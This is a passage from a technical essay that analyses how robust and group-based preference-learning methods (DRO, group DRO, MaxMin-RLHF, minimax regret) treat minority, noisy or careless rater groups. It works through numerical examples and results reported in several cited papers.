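| Regret optimisation, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Standard DRO | 0.79 |

Standard DRO and both ensembles did worse than methods with no explicit robustness, which is good evidence that pessimism can hurt more than it helps. The evidence for regret is weaker, because the simpler version also did worse than PPO and GRPO. Wang and colleagues also recommend calibrating the radius and tuning other settings with a stronger reward model like the one that scores the results. A developer would not have that advantage if people were the final judges. No people rated the answers in the main comparison.

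The method looks at first as if it could represent a diverse population. Wang and colleagues give each user a separate reward function and place a Wasserstein set around distributions of these functions. But a model's average reward across users is the same as its reward under the average user:

average over users of [average over answers of r(user, answer)] = average over answers of [average over users of r(user, answer)].

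The best model for a given population and the regret also depend only on this average. The adversary gains nothing by making users more or less alike. It can move the average reward by δ by shifting every user's reward by δ, and no smaller change to the distribution would move the average that far. Wang and colleagues prove that the set of distributions therefore reduces to a set of average rewards within δ of the learned one.

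The average reward gap on the example pair is 1.48. The objective treats groups M and N exactly like a population in which everyone has a gap of 1.48, or one in which half have a gap of 10 and the other half −7.04. In the last population, a model that always writes A would serve half the users very badly, but the regret for the average user would still be zero. Accounting for such differences requires an objective that does not average users' rewards first, such as DARC's penalty for spread or regret measured separately for each group.

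With unlimited labels from both groups, ordinary reward modelling learns a gap of 1.15, which differs from the true average because pooled training averages choice probabilities instead of rewards. The radius therefore has to stay above 0.33 just to include the true average, no matter how many labels are collected.

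## What does protecting the worst-off group assume about groups?

Group DRO computes a loss for each group, rather than an average over all users, and trains the model to lower whichever loss is highest. The method comes from fairness research, where a typical problem was a speech recogniser that worked well on average but badly for people with certain accents. Applying it to preferences raises a new difficulty because groups M and N want different answers, whereas speakers with different accents all want an accurate transcript.

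### Protecting groups nobody has identified

Online services often don't know who their users are, so Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, looked for a way to protect groups without identifying their members. They also worried about feedback loops. If a model serves a minority badly, some members leave, so the next version has less data about the group and serves those who remain even worse.

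Their method needs only one fact about the population, which is the smallest share α that any group makes up. It then applies DRO to all distributions of records within a chi-squared radius of

ρ = (1/α − 1)².

For a 20% group this is (5 − 1)², or 16. Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss over this set is at least as high as the loss of any group of that size, whoever its members are. Lowering the worst-case loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the loss of every such group.

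The set is larger than necessary. No record can be more than 1/α times as common within a group as in the whole population, so the group's chi-squared distance from the population is at most 1/α − 1, or 4 for a 20% group. With a radius of 4, the adversary can already put all the weight on the worst 20% of records, and with a radius of 16 it can put it all on the worst 6%.

On the example pair, the chi-squared set produces a tie at any radius above 0.37. The formula gives a radius above 0.37 whenever α is below 62%, so protecting any minority this way means learning nothing from the pair unless other pairs share its parameters.

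The ceiling is close to the true worst group loss when everyone in a group has the same loss. It is loose when a group that does well on average includes a few people who do very badly, because the adversary selects those few. Preference labels rarely give everyone in a group the same loss, because members of both groups sometimes choose A and sometimes B. An adversary that selects the highest-loss records therefore selects labels for B rather than members of group N. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the implied minorities may differ from real demographic groups, and that an attacker's records can easily resemble a minority's.

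The researchers tested distributionally robust optimization (DRO) on autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand crowd workers retyped tweets in one dialect or the other, and the researchers used their ratings to simulate how the number of users would change. DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%, while slightly worsening results for the majority. These results from real people are encouraging, but everyone wanted the same thing, which was help typing the tweet in front of them.

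### Using known groups

If records carry group tags, the developer can use a much narrower set. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let the adversary choose any mixture of predefined groups but not change the records within a group. The expected loss is linear in the mixture weights, so the worst mixture always consists of a single group, and the objective becomes

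min over θ of [ max over groups g of the average loss on g ].

This objective has no radius, and it doesn't depend on how large the groups are.

Sagawa and colleagues defined groups by combining the correct label with a misleading feature, such as the background of a bird photograph. In one dataset, only 56 of 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. Group DRO often failed at first because large networks fitted every training image, which left no group with a high loss to reduce. On CelebA, accuracy for the worst-off group was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. A strong penalty on large parameters prevented a perfect fit, and accuracy for that group was then 37.8% with ordinary training and 86.7% with group DRO.

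Each photograph had one correct label, so a good enough model could label every group's photographs correctly. But when groups M and N give opposite labels to the same pair, no model can fit both unless its input identifies whose preference it is predicting.

### Group-robust DPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, put the DPO loss into this objective. Training alternates between two updates. If a record from group g has loss ℓ, the algorithm first multiplies the group's weight by

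exp(η · ℓ · N/N_g)

and rescales the weights to add up to one. Here η is a step size, N is the number of records and N_g is the number from group g. It then takes an ordinary DPO step on that record, scaled by the group's new weight and by N/N_g.

The algorithm draws few records from a small group but weights each one more heavily, by the factor N/N_g, so a group's size doesn't affect the average update. It does affect how fast training converges. Under the error bound that Ramesh and colleagues prove, training needs 20 times as many steps when the smallest group has 1% of the records as when it has 20%.

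On the example pair, suppose the model starts at s = 0.76 without knowing which group a prompt comes from. Group M's average loss is 0.39 and group N's is 1.20, so group N gains weight and the model moves towards B. The difference between the two losses is

loss of N − loss of M = 0.7 · log[s/(1 − s)],

which is positive when the model leans towards A, negative when it leans towards B, and zero at s = 0.5. Any lean makes one group worse off than it would be at a tie, so the worst-group solution is a tie. At that point group N has 57% of the weight, whether it makes up 20% of raters or 1%.

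More generally, if all groups prefer the same option in a single pair, a flexible model learns the preference of the group that prefers it least strongly. If any two groups prefer different options, the model learns a tie.

Weighting every group equally is a simpler way to ignore group size. Ramesh and colleagues also propose a compromise that minimises (1 − χ) times an average loss plus χ times the worst group's loss. In the table, the average weights each group by its share of the population.

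| Group N's share of raters | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Compromise, χ = 0.25 | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

A tie under DPO also leaves the odds of A against B unchanged from the reference model. If the reference model already produced A nine times out of ten, the finished model still does, so the tie only keeps training from making things worse for group N.

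Group DRO avoids the impossible combinations of preferences that DPO-PRO allows, because every distribution it considers is a possible mixture of the groups. On the second pair from earlier, group M chooses A with probability 0.7 and group N always chooses A. If both pairs are equally common, group N's weight rises only to 36%, because the model already fits group N well on the second pair. The model learns probabilities of 0.65 on the first pair and 0.81 on the second.

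Ramesh and colleagues avoid the conflict by including the group's name in the prompt. A flexible model can then learn 0.9 for group M and 0.2 for group N, even when trained with ordinary DPO on the same prompts. Group DRO therefore helps only if the model lacks the capacity, data or training time to fit every group well. Naming the group in the prompt also requires someone to tell the finished model which group a user belongs to, so this approach doesn't protect users who don't say.

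### Five countries, one opinion each

Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the percentage of people in each country who chose each option. They used 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. Each prompt named the country, and the model, Gemma-2B, answered with the letter of an option. They replaced the DPO loss with the identity preference optimisation (IPO) loss. IPO pushes the gap between two answers' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, towards a fixed target.

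Over five runs, the robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-off country, and the countries' losses were closer together. The test set held a tenth of the questions, only about 31 to 71 per country, so the estimates for individual countries are rough.

Countries 2 and 5 gained the most weight. If the paper numbers countries in the order it lists them, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. China, which had the least data, was among the countries the model already served well. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the questions for the two worst-off countries were harder for the base model. The test is therefore better evidence about unequal difficulty than about neglected minorities.

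The training data also leaves out disagreement within a country. The winning answer in each training pair was the country's most popular option, and the losing answer was another option chosen at random. If a country had the same population as the example pair, every record comparing A and B would favour A, and group N's preference would not appear in the data. Nor does the data show how much support the winning option had. At the setting Ramesh and colleagues used, the IPO target was a gap of 50 for every pair, whether the winning option had 35% support or 95%. Their stated goal was to match each country's distribution of opinion, but this training data contains only its most common opinion.

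### Inferring groups from choices

Many datasets identify raters but not their groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) infers groups from raters' choices. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Then, at each step of training the language model, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that reward, with the usual KL penalty.

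Their argument for separate rewards is what they call an impossibility result. They measure the diversity between two groups by the total variation distance between their preferences, which is 0.7 on the example pair. A single reward model learns the pooled rate, which differs from a group's own rate by

(1 − the group's share) × 0.7.

That is 0.14 for group M and 0.56 for group N. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind on the error in the reward, and another on how much worse off a group is than with a model trained for it alone. Both bounds grow as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. However, no single language model, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, can serve two groups that want opposite things as well as a separate model for each would. The result shows that averaging leaves minorities worse off, but not that raising the lowest reward is the best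 way to divide the loss between groups.

Comparing groups by reward also brings back the problem of where to set zero on each group's reward scale. Suppose the model can write only A or B, and ignore the KL penalty. If everyone's reward for B is zero, group N has the lower reward whenever the model writes A, so the best model always writes B. If everyone's reward for A is zero, the best model always writes A. If each group's two rewards add up to zero, the best model writes each answer half the time.

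### How many choices reveal a group?

Recovering groups takes several labels per rater. With one label each on the example pair, the algorithm puts everyone who chose A in one group and everyone who chose B in the other. Both groups then look unanimous, although a third of the raters who chose B belong to group M. With ten labels per rater on pairs like this one, and the correct reward models, the algorithm would misassign only 0.2% of group M and 0.6% of group N. If only one question in ten divided the groups this sharply, each rater would have to label about 100 pairs for the same accuracy.

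The algorithm also finds groups that don't exist. Suppose that everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake 24% of the time, and each rater labels ten such pairs. When set to find two groups, the algorithm can put 56% of raters in a group that chose A 86% of the time and the other 44% in a group that chose A 64% of the time, even though the two differ only by luck. Group DRO would then learn 0.64 instead of the pooled 0.76, although the true share of people who prefer A is 1.

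Chakraborty and colleagues designed their tests with clear groups. In the first, 80% of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The same reviews could satisfy both groups because neither group cared much about the feature that mattered to the other.

The second test used GPT-4 to imitate raters, with 30 training raters in each of two groups. The algorithm sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. Ordinary reward models predicted the minority's choices with 70% accuracy when the groups were equally large, but with only 42% accuracy, worse than guessing, when the majority was ten times as large.

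The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, for three pairs of groups. The table shows the average of the three win rates against the untrained model, as judged by GPT-4.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, groups equally large | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

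MaxMin-RLHF appears to have used groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the second row. The second group's advantage there is about four points, which could easily be due to chance with only 50 test prompts per pair of groups. The much larger gap in the last row combines the effects of the method and of having enough data from the minority.

### When the minority is small

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF reached rough parity between the groups only when the minority supplied about 20% of the data. This is because each group's reward model learns only from that group's labels, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, a 1% group has 100, so its error bound is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. The 20% threshold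 is therefore specific to this experiment, and a 1% group might have enough labels in a dataset of ten million, where it would supply 100,000.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose an alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, which describes every group's reward as a weighted combination of a few shared traits. Only the weights differ between groups, so the developer can use the whole dataset to learn the traits. The paper states a bound in which every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This bound can't hold for a group with almost no labels, because the developer still has to learn that group's weights from the group's own choices.

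The table gives the minority's average score on film reviews and on mathematics problems. With the true rewards instead of learned ones, the scores were 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

| Minority's share of data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
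| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small, and in the mathematics task it did slightly worse once the minority had 15% of the data. Both tasks were designed so that the groups had something in common. In the mathematics task, for example, both groups cared somewhat about correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brevity and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions.

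### Every rater a group

A developer can avoid defining groups by treating each rater as a separate group. *Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) builds an ambiguity set from all mixtures of individual raters, and optionally of different populations of inputs. Minimising the worst case then means minimising the loss for whichever rater the model currently predicts worst, which is group DRO with one person per group.

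The raters determine the size of the set, so there is no radius to tune. If each rater always gives the same answer to the same question, the largest total variation distance between any two members of the set equals the highest disagreement rate between any two raters. With ten raters, 375 shared questions are enough to estimate this rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Venkatesh and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can guarantee an excess error below half that rate. They tested the theory only on simulated data.

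When raters are inconsistent, observed disagreement overstates the size of the ambiguity set. Two members of group M have identical preferences on the example pair but would give different answers 18% of the time. Venkatesh and colleagues treat this as a safe overestimate, which it is for a guarantee, but it is less safe for judging whether two people's preferences differ.

The method also requires all raters to label the same questions, which is realistic for a panel of radiologists but not for the 3,196 raters of Community Alignment. And it gives a single rater a lot of influence. If 99 raters agreed on every pair and one always chose the opposite, the worst-case solution would be a tie on every pair. That much influence may be right for a radiologist who alone notices a rare tumour, but not for a rater who has misread the instructions.

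### Which groups count?

All these methods work as intended only if the groups are known or recoverable, internally uniform, and complete, and have reliable labels. The table shows how the result on the example pair changes when one of these conditions fails.

| Condition | How it fails | Learned probability s |
|---|---|---|
| Known or recoverable | Everyone prefers A but slips 24% of the time, and the developer infers two groups from one label per rater | 0.50 |
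| Uniform inside | The tags are countries, and each has the same 80:20 mixture of M and N | 0.76 |
| Complete | The developer recruited nobody from group N | 0.90 |
| Reliable | Both groups choose A with probability 0.9, but a third group clicks at random | 0.50 |

In the second row, group DRO gives the same result as ordinary training because every country has the same pooled preference rate. It helps more if the tags correlate with the real division. If group N made up 10% of one country and 40% of another, the model would learn 0.62, the second country's rate. Countries are probably weak proxies for values, since the five-country survey found wide differences within each one.

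Other tags may work better. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examined votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

The five pairs of models that divided groups most had reversal rates of 42–47%, mainly because people who wrote in English preferred different models from people who wrote in languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* responds by choosing a random mixture of models instead of a single winner, and lets the adversary change the groups' shares only within a set radius. Larger radii raised the win rate in the worst-off group and modestly lowered it in the best-served groups. Limiting the radius also lets a group's size affect the result, as it does in TPO.

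Dividing people into smaller groups makes each group more uniform but leaves fewer labels for each. It also changes what "worst-off" means. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of prompt optimisation, points out that a worst-group score depends on which group happens to be lowest and on how many groups there are. Suppose a model is 70% accurate for everyone and the developer tests it on 50 comparisons per group. The lowest score would average about 62% with five groups and about 55% with fifty, even though no group is actually worse off than another.

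## Does the worst case pick the neglected group or the noisy one?

A group can have the highest loss because the model serves it badly, or because its labels are so inconsistent that no model could predict them. Group DRO treats the two cases alike. To tell them apart, a developer has to know how low each group's loss could go.

### The loss floor

Suppose that a group chooses A with probability p. If the model predicts s, the group's average loss is

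−p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s),

which is smallest at s = p. Putting p in place of s gives the loss floor, the loss that remains even under the best possible model:

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The floor is zero for a unanimous group and reaches its maximum, 0.693, for an even split.

Now take two groups with the same taste. Careful raters choose A 90% of the time. Careless raters click at random on three quarters of their comparisons and otherwise choose as the careful ones do, so they choose A 60% of the time. The floors are 0.325 and 0.673. The difference between the two losses is

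careless loss − careful loss = 0.3 · log[s/(1 − s)],

so the careless group has the higher loss under any model that leans towards A. Group DRO puts all its weight on that group and stops at s = 0.60, even if careless raters make up only 1% of the pool. The careful group's loss is then 0.551, far above its floor. Nobody gains from this, because the careless raters would also have been better served by a model that had learned 0.90.

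Careful raters also have a high floor if the developer asks them to compare answers of nearly equal quality or if they firmly disagree with each other.

### Experiments with noisy groups

This weakness has been known for several years. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) trained a linear classifier on three groups with 450, 450 and 100 records. One rule gave the correct label in every group, but the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in one of the large groups. The lowest possible average loss was therefore about 0.50 in the noisy group and zero in the other two.

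Group DRO trained only on the noisy group and gave no weight to the clean group of 100 records, the kind of group it is supposed to protect. Its worst-group loss on test data was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the researchers' own method, and the parameters it learned varied more from run to run (a variance of 1.88 against 0.32).

At each step, the alternative method trains on the group whose update most reduces the average loss across all groups. Piratla and colleagues proved that the method settles where the equally weighted average of the group losses stops improving. A flexible model would therefore learn 0.75 from the careful and careless groups, and 0.55 from groups M and N. The method avoids focusing on noisy groups by giving up priority for the worst-off group.

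*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that other methods for stopping models from relying on misleading features, such as a photograph's background, can also do much worse when labels are wrong, whether or not group tags are available. A high loss floor may not be the only reason wrong labels hurt group DRO. In the bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, the label is part of what defines a group, so a flipped label may also put a photograph in the wrong group. Preference data avoid that problem if the groups are known sets of people, but not if the developer infers the groups from choices.

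Jo and colleagues propose a remedy that compares the training records with a small validation set that has correct labels and group tags, and gives less weight to records that fit this set badly. It doesn't use the loss, and it still worked when the wrong labels were concentrated in minority groups, where an earlier method that corrects labels from similar records did much worse. But while an expert can supply the correct labels for photographs of birds, for preferences someone would have to decide which of group N's labels are correct, which is the question the developer started with.

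There is also a theoretical version of the problem. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, studied group DRO for the simplest possible network, a single neuron, when an adversary may have changed labels in any way. They proved that an efficient algorithm can get close to the best parameters, with a squared error of at most

C × (the worst group's loss under the best model) + a small term,

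where C is a constant. If nine groups have perfect labels and the tenth has very noisy ones, the tenth sets the guarantee for all of them.

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that wrong labels produce erratic losses during training while records from a neglected minority have consistently high losses, so a method that keeps selecting high-loss records will mostly pick the minority. In its tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, selecting high-loss records still beat selecting records at random after the researchers had flipped 10% or 20% of the labels. That supports the method but doesn't directly test the explanation. The argument also offers little help to group DRO, because averaging a careless group's loss over hundreds of records removes the erratic variation that would have revealed the noise.

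### Comparing each group with its own best result

A more direct solution is to subtract each group's floor from its loss before comparing groups. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes minimising the largest regret across distributions, where regret is a model's loss minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves on that distribution. This regret is calculated separately for each group, whereas the regret over reward functions discussed earlier concerned the average user.

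Their example uses squared error. One distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the means are 0.1 and 0.5. The only available estimates are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Estimate | Loss, constant distribution | Loss, noisy distribution | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

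DRO chooses 0.6, which reduces the loss on the noisy distribution by 0.03 but increases it on the other by 0.21. Minimising the largest regret gives 0.3. A follow-up, *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023), adds that group DRO is especially exposed to this problem because groups can differ so much.

For preference labels, the excess loss of a group is its loss minus its floor. The worst excess loss is smallest where the two groups' excess losses are equal. For the careful and careless raters, that means

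0.3 · log[s/(1 − s)] = 0.673 − 0.325,

which gives s = 0.76. The next table applies the same calculation to other groups. In each row, 80% of raters choose A with probability 0.9.

| The other 20% of raters | Their floor | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Smallest worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, choose A 60% of the time | 0.673 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Click entirely at random | 0.693 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
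| Group N, choose A 20% of the time | 0.500 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

Subtracting the floor undoes only about half of the damage in the first two rows. The careless group still gets 46% of the weight, down from all of it, because the method treats 0.60 as that group's true preference. Ordinary training does better in both rows, but only because these groups are small. In the last row, the correction hurts the neglected group, N. Its choices are slightly less consistent than group M's, so its floor is higher and the model moves back towards A.

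If the developer knew that three quarters of the careless group's clicks were random, correcting the labels would be better than correcting the loss. Random clicks at that rate amount to a flip rate of 0.375, and the robust DPO formula turns the recorded 0.60 into

(0.60 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.90.

With the correction, both groups show the same preference, and group DRO learns 0.90. But the noisy group would need about 16 times as many labels for the same precision. And if its preference really were mild, the correction would make it look strong.

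Regret can also make a worse choice than DRO. In another example from Agarwal and Zhang, one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and a second has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. The second looks clearly better. But a third model has losses of 0 and 1, so the lowest loss available on the first distribution is zero. Measured against that, the first model's largest regret is 0.5 and the second's is just over 0.5. Minimising the largest regret therefore picks the first model, which is only slightly better on the first distribution, although its loss on the second is 0.5 higher. The outcome can thus depend on an alternative that nobody would choose.

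### Errors in the estimated floor

In real data the floor is unknown, so the developer has to estimate it by training a reference model for each group and measuring its loss on held-out labels. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) did this for medical predictions in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, grouping patients by which tests they had had. They proved that errors in the estimated floors matter only if they differ between groups. If training finds the optimum, the worst excess loss is higher than the best possible one by at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors.

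With the careful and careless raters, for example, the learned probability stays at 0.76 if the developer underestimates both floors by 0.16. If the developer underestimates only the careless group's floor by that amount, the probability falls to 0.65. An error of 0.23 lowers it to 0.60, the same as under group DRO.

Konti and colleagues simulated three groups of patients. One group of 3,000 had such uninformative tests that its floor was 1.01, close to the 1.10 that guessing gives. Another group of only 100 had precise tests and a floor of 0.12. The worst excess loss, averaged over six runs, was 0.27 with group DRO and 0.12 when they subtracted the estimated floors. This is good evidence that the correction helps when floors differ widely and the developer can estimate them well.

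The results for real patients, from four heart clinics, were less clear. The Swiss clinic had only 123 patients. The researchers lowered each estimate by a margin for uncertainty, which reduced the Swiss floor from 0.238 to 0.076. Subtracting the floors then gave a higher worst excess loss than group DRO (0.276 against 0.197) but a lower worst-group loss (0.558 against 0.589). Strangely, each method did better on the measure the other was minimising. The excess losses depend on the same unreliable floors, so I would not read much into them.

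Groups with fewer records get a larger margin, which raises their apparent excess loss and therefore their weight. In preference data, this would favour small groups of raters whether they were neglected or merely careless.

### One floor, several causes

Even a perfect estimate of the floor doesn't explain where it comes from. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) separates three properties of the responses to a question: the overall lean towards one answer, the lasting disagreement between raters, and the share of responses that are not really a preference, such as a tie or a refusal. The paper proves that anonymous choices between two answers reveal only the overall lean. The table shows three groups that all choose A 60% of the time and have the same floor of 0.673.

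| Group | Two raters disagree | One rater changes their answer | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.6 | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A, 80% have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Asking the same people again separates the second group from the others, because lasting disagreement is twice the difference between the first two columns. Letting raters decline to choose identifies the third group. Saravanan and colleagues suggest treating the variation as noise for the first group, personalising the model for the second, and asking for more information for the third. Subtracting the floor treats all three groups alike. For the second group, this means accepting that 40% of its members will get an answer they don't want.

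Doing this for every question would take many repeated answers. The researchers can guarantee 95% confidence in telling apart the cases in their simulation only if about 9,000 people answer a single question twice, although far fewer were enough in practice. A developer who only wants a group's average consistency can spread the repeats over many questions, and 400 repeats would estimate the average to within about five percentage points.

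### When carelessness looks like a weak preference

Methods that compare groups by reward instead of loss have a related problem. In the Bradley–Terry model, we can write a group's choices as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(c · [u(A) − u(B)]),

where u is how much the group values an answer and c is how reliably its members choose the one they value more. Labels reveal only the product. A group that chooses its preferred answer 60% of the time has a learned reward gap of 0.41, while one that does so 90% of the time has a gap of 2.20. The first group may care less, or it may care just as much and have a c only 18% as large.

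This matters when the groups want different answers. Suppose careful raters choose A with probability 0.9 and careless raters choose B with probability 0.6. Let a be the probability that the finished model writes A, and ignore the KL penalty. If each group's reward is zero for the answer it dislikes, the average rewards are 2.20a for the careful group and 0.41(1 − a) for the careless group. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at a = 0.16, so the model writes B 84% of the time.

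Minimising the largest regret reverses this. The regrets, 2.20(1 − a) and 0.41a, are equal at a = 0.84, so the model writes A 84% of the time. If zero is instead set at the midpoint between each group's two rewards, favouring either A or B gives one group a negative average, so maximising the lowest reward makes the model write them equally often. The table shows how often the model writes B as the second group becomes less consistent.

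| Second group's support for B | Maximin reward, zero at disliked answer | Minimax regret | Maximin reward, zero at midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 51% | 98% | 2% | 50% |

In the first row, where the groups are equally consistent, all three rules agree. They disagree in the other rows only because the second group's learned reward gap shrinks. If that group cares as much as the first but answers carelessly, it would be right to give each answer half the time in every row. But a developer who maximises the lowest reward nearly always gives the careless group's preferred answer, and one who minimises regret nearly always gives the first group's. If the second group is instead almost indifferent, minimising regret is sensible, and maximising the lowest reward lets people who hardly care overrule people who care a lot.

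Rescaling every group's reward gap to the same size would make the groups tie in every case. This avoids penalising or rewarding carelessness, but only by assuming that every group cares equally about every question.

### What one comparison per rater cannot show

An egalitarian developer needs to know how an answer's benefits are spread across people. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards together, is higher for the first answer, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. But if each rater compares the two answers once, the labels split evenly, as they would if nobody cared which answer they got.

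Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help if each goes to a different person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves this for raters whose reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. For example, suppose half the people in one population love detail, half hate it, and nobody cares about warmth. In a second population, people are divided the same way about warmth, and nobody cares about detail. Any single comparison in which both features differ splits 50:50 in both populations, but the fairest answer has moderate detail in the first and moderate warmth in the second.

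Asking each person two questions reveals the difference:

- The first question offers a detailed, warm answer or a brief, cold one.
- The second offers a detailed, cold answer or a brief, warm one.

In the first population, everyone who picks the detailed answer the first time picks it again. In the second, everyone who picks it the first time switches to the brief answer. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes, if the developer can ask about every combination of features. The developer can then use that distribution to penalise an answer for the spread in people's rewards, much as DARC does, or to choose a set of answers that serves different people.

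In Ge and colleagues' model, one comparison per rater identifies the average reward. This seems to contradict a result that Halpern and colleagues describe, that win rates generally can't identify average reward because a curve like the logistic compresses large gaps. For example, if 80% of raters have a gap of 1 in favour of A and 20% have a gap of 10 in favour of B, about 58% of labels favour A, although B has the higher average reward. Ge and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every rater's set of weights has the same total length, so nobody can care more than anyone else overall.

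Without that assumption, very careful raters can make matters worse. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same c. When c is 20, raters already choose the better answer 99% of the time at a gap of 0.25, so the labels barely distinguish that gap from a gap of 1. Halpern and colleagues report that when c is large, any method with one comparison per rater can fall short of the best average reward by a factor of about c/2 in the worst case. For ordinary reward learning without a KL penalty, the factor is at least about c.

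Measuring inequality requires knowing who gave each label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about raters, no method that fits a model by minimising an average loss over records can reliably estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, however many labels it uses.

Other kinds of question can reveal more, but carelessness affects them too. Ge and colleagues show that one comparison per rater is enough if raters also report whether their preference is strong, and many datasets already collect such ratings. But the proof requires "strong" to mean the same thing to everyone, and a careless rater may answer at random. Researchers have also proposed asking people to choose the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to decide. A quick choice may indicate a strong preference, but it could equally come from someone who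 didn't read the answers.

Asking the same question twice doesn't distinguish a weak preference from careless answering. Someone who mildly prefers B and someone who strongly prefers it but often clicks at random can both choose B 60% of the time, independently on each occasion. Both would then give the same answer both times 52% of the time.

Questions with an obvious answer can separate careless raters from careful raters with mild preferences. Suppose careful raters answer such questions correctly 99% of the time, even if their preferences elsewhere are mild. People who click at random on three quarters of their comparisons will then answer correctly only 62% of the time. With 50 such questions, we would expect about 31 correct answers from the careless group and 49 or 50 from the careful one. The developer could then correct the careless group's labels before comparing rewards. In the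 example above, this would raise that group's support for B from 60% to 90%, and all three rules would produce each answer half the time.

Using easy questions to estimate how often people make mistakes works only if they are as careless about hard questions as about easy ones. The raters in PluriHarms were far more consistent on some questions than on others, so a developer who relied on easy questions would probably underestimate how often people make mistakes on hard ones.

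## Do worst-case objectives favour particular populations?

Even if every rater is careful and the developer knows every loss floor, group DRO protects only the groups on the developer's list. A listed group can influence the model as much at 1% of the population as at 20%, while people outside every listed group have no influence.

### Drawing up the list

The table below keeps the raters' preferences the same as before and changes only how the developer groups them, with 80% in group M and 20% in group N.

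| Listed groups | Learned s, equal group weights | Learned s, group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Half of M; the other half of M with N | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| M; N | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| M; half of N; the other half of N | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Merging group N with part of group M hides much of N's dissent. Under group DRO, splitting N matters only if the parts have different preferences, because identical halves each have the same loss as the whole group. Equal weighting is easier to exploit, since splitting N into identical halves is enough to make the model prefer B.

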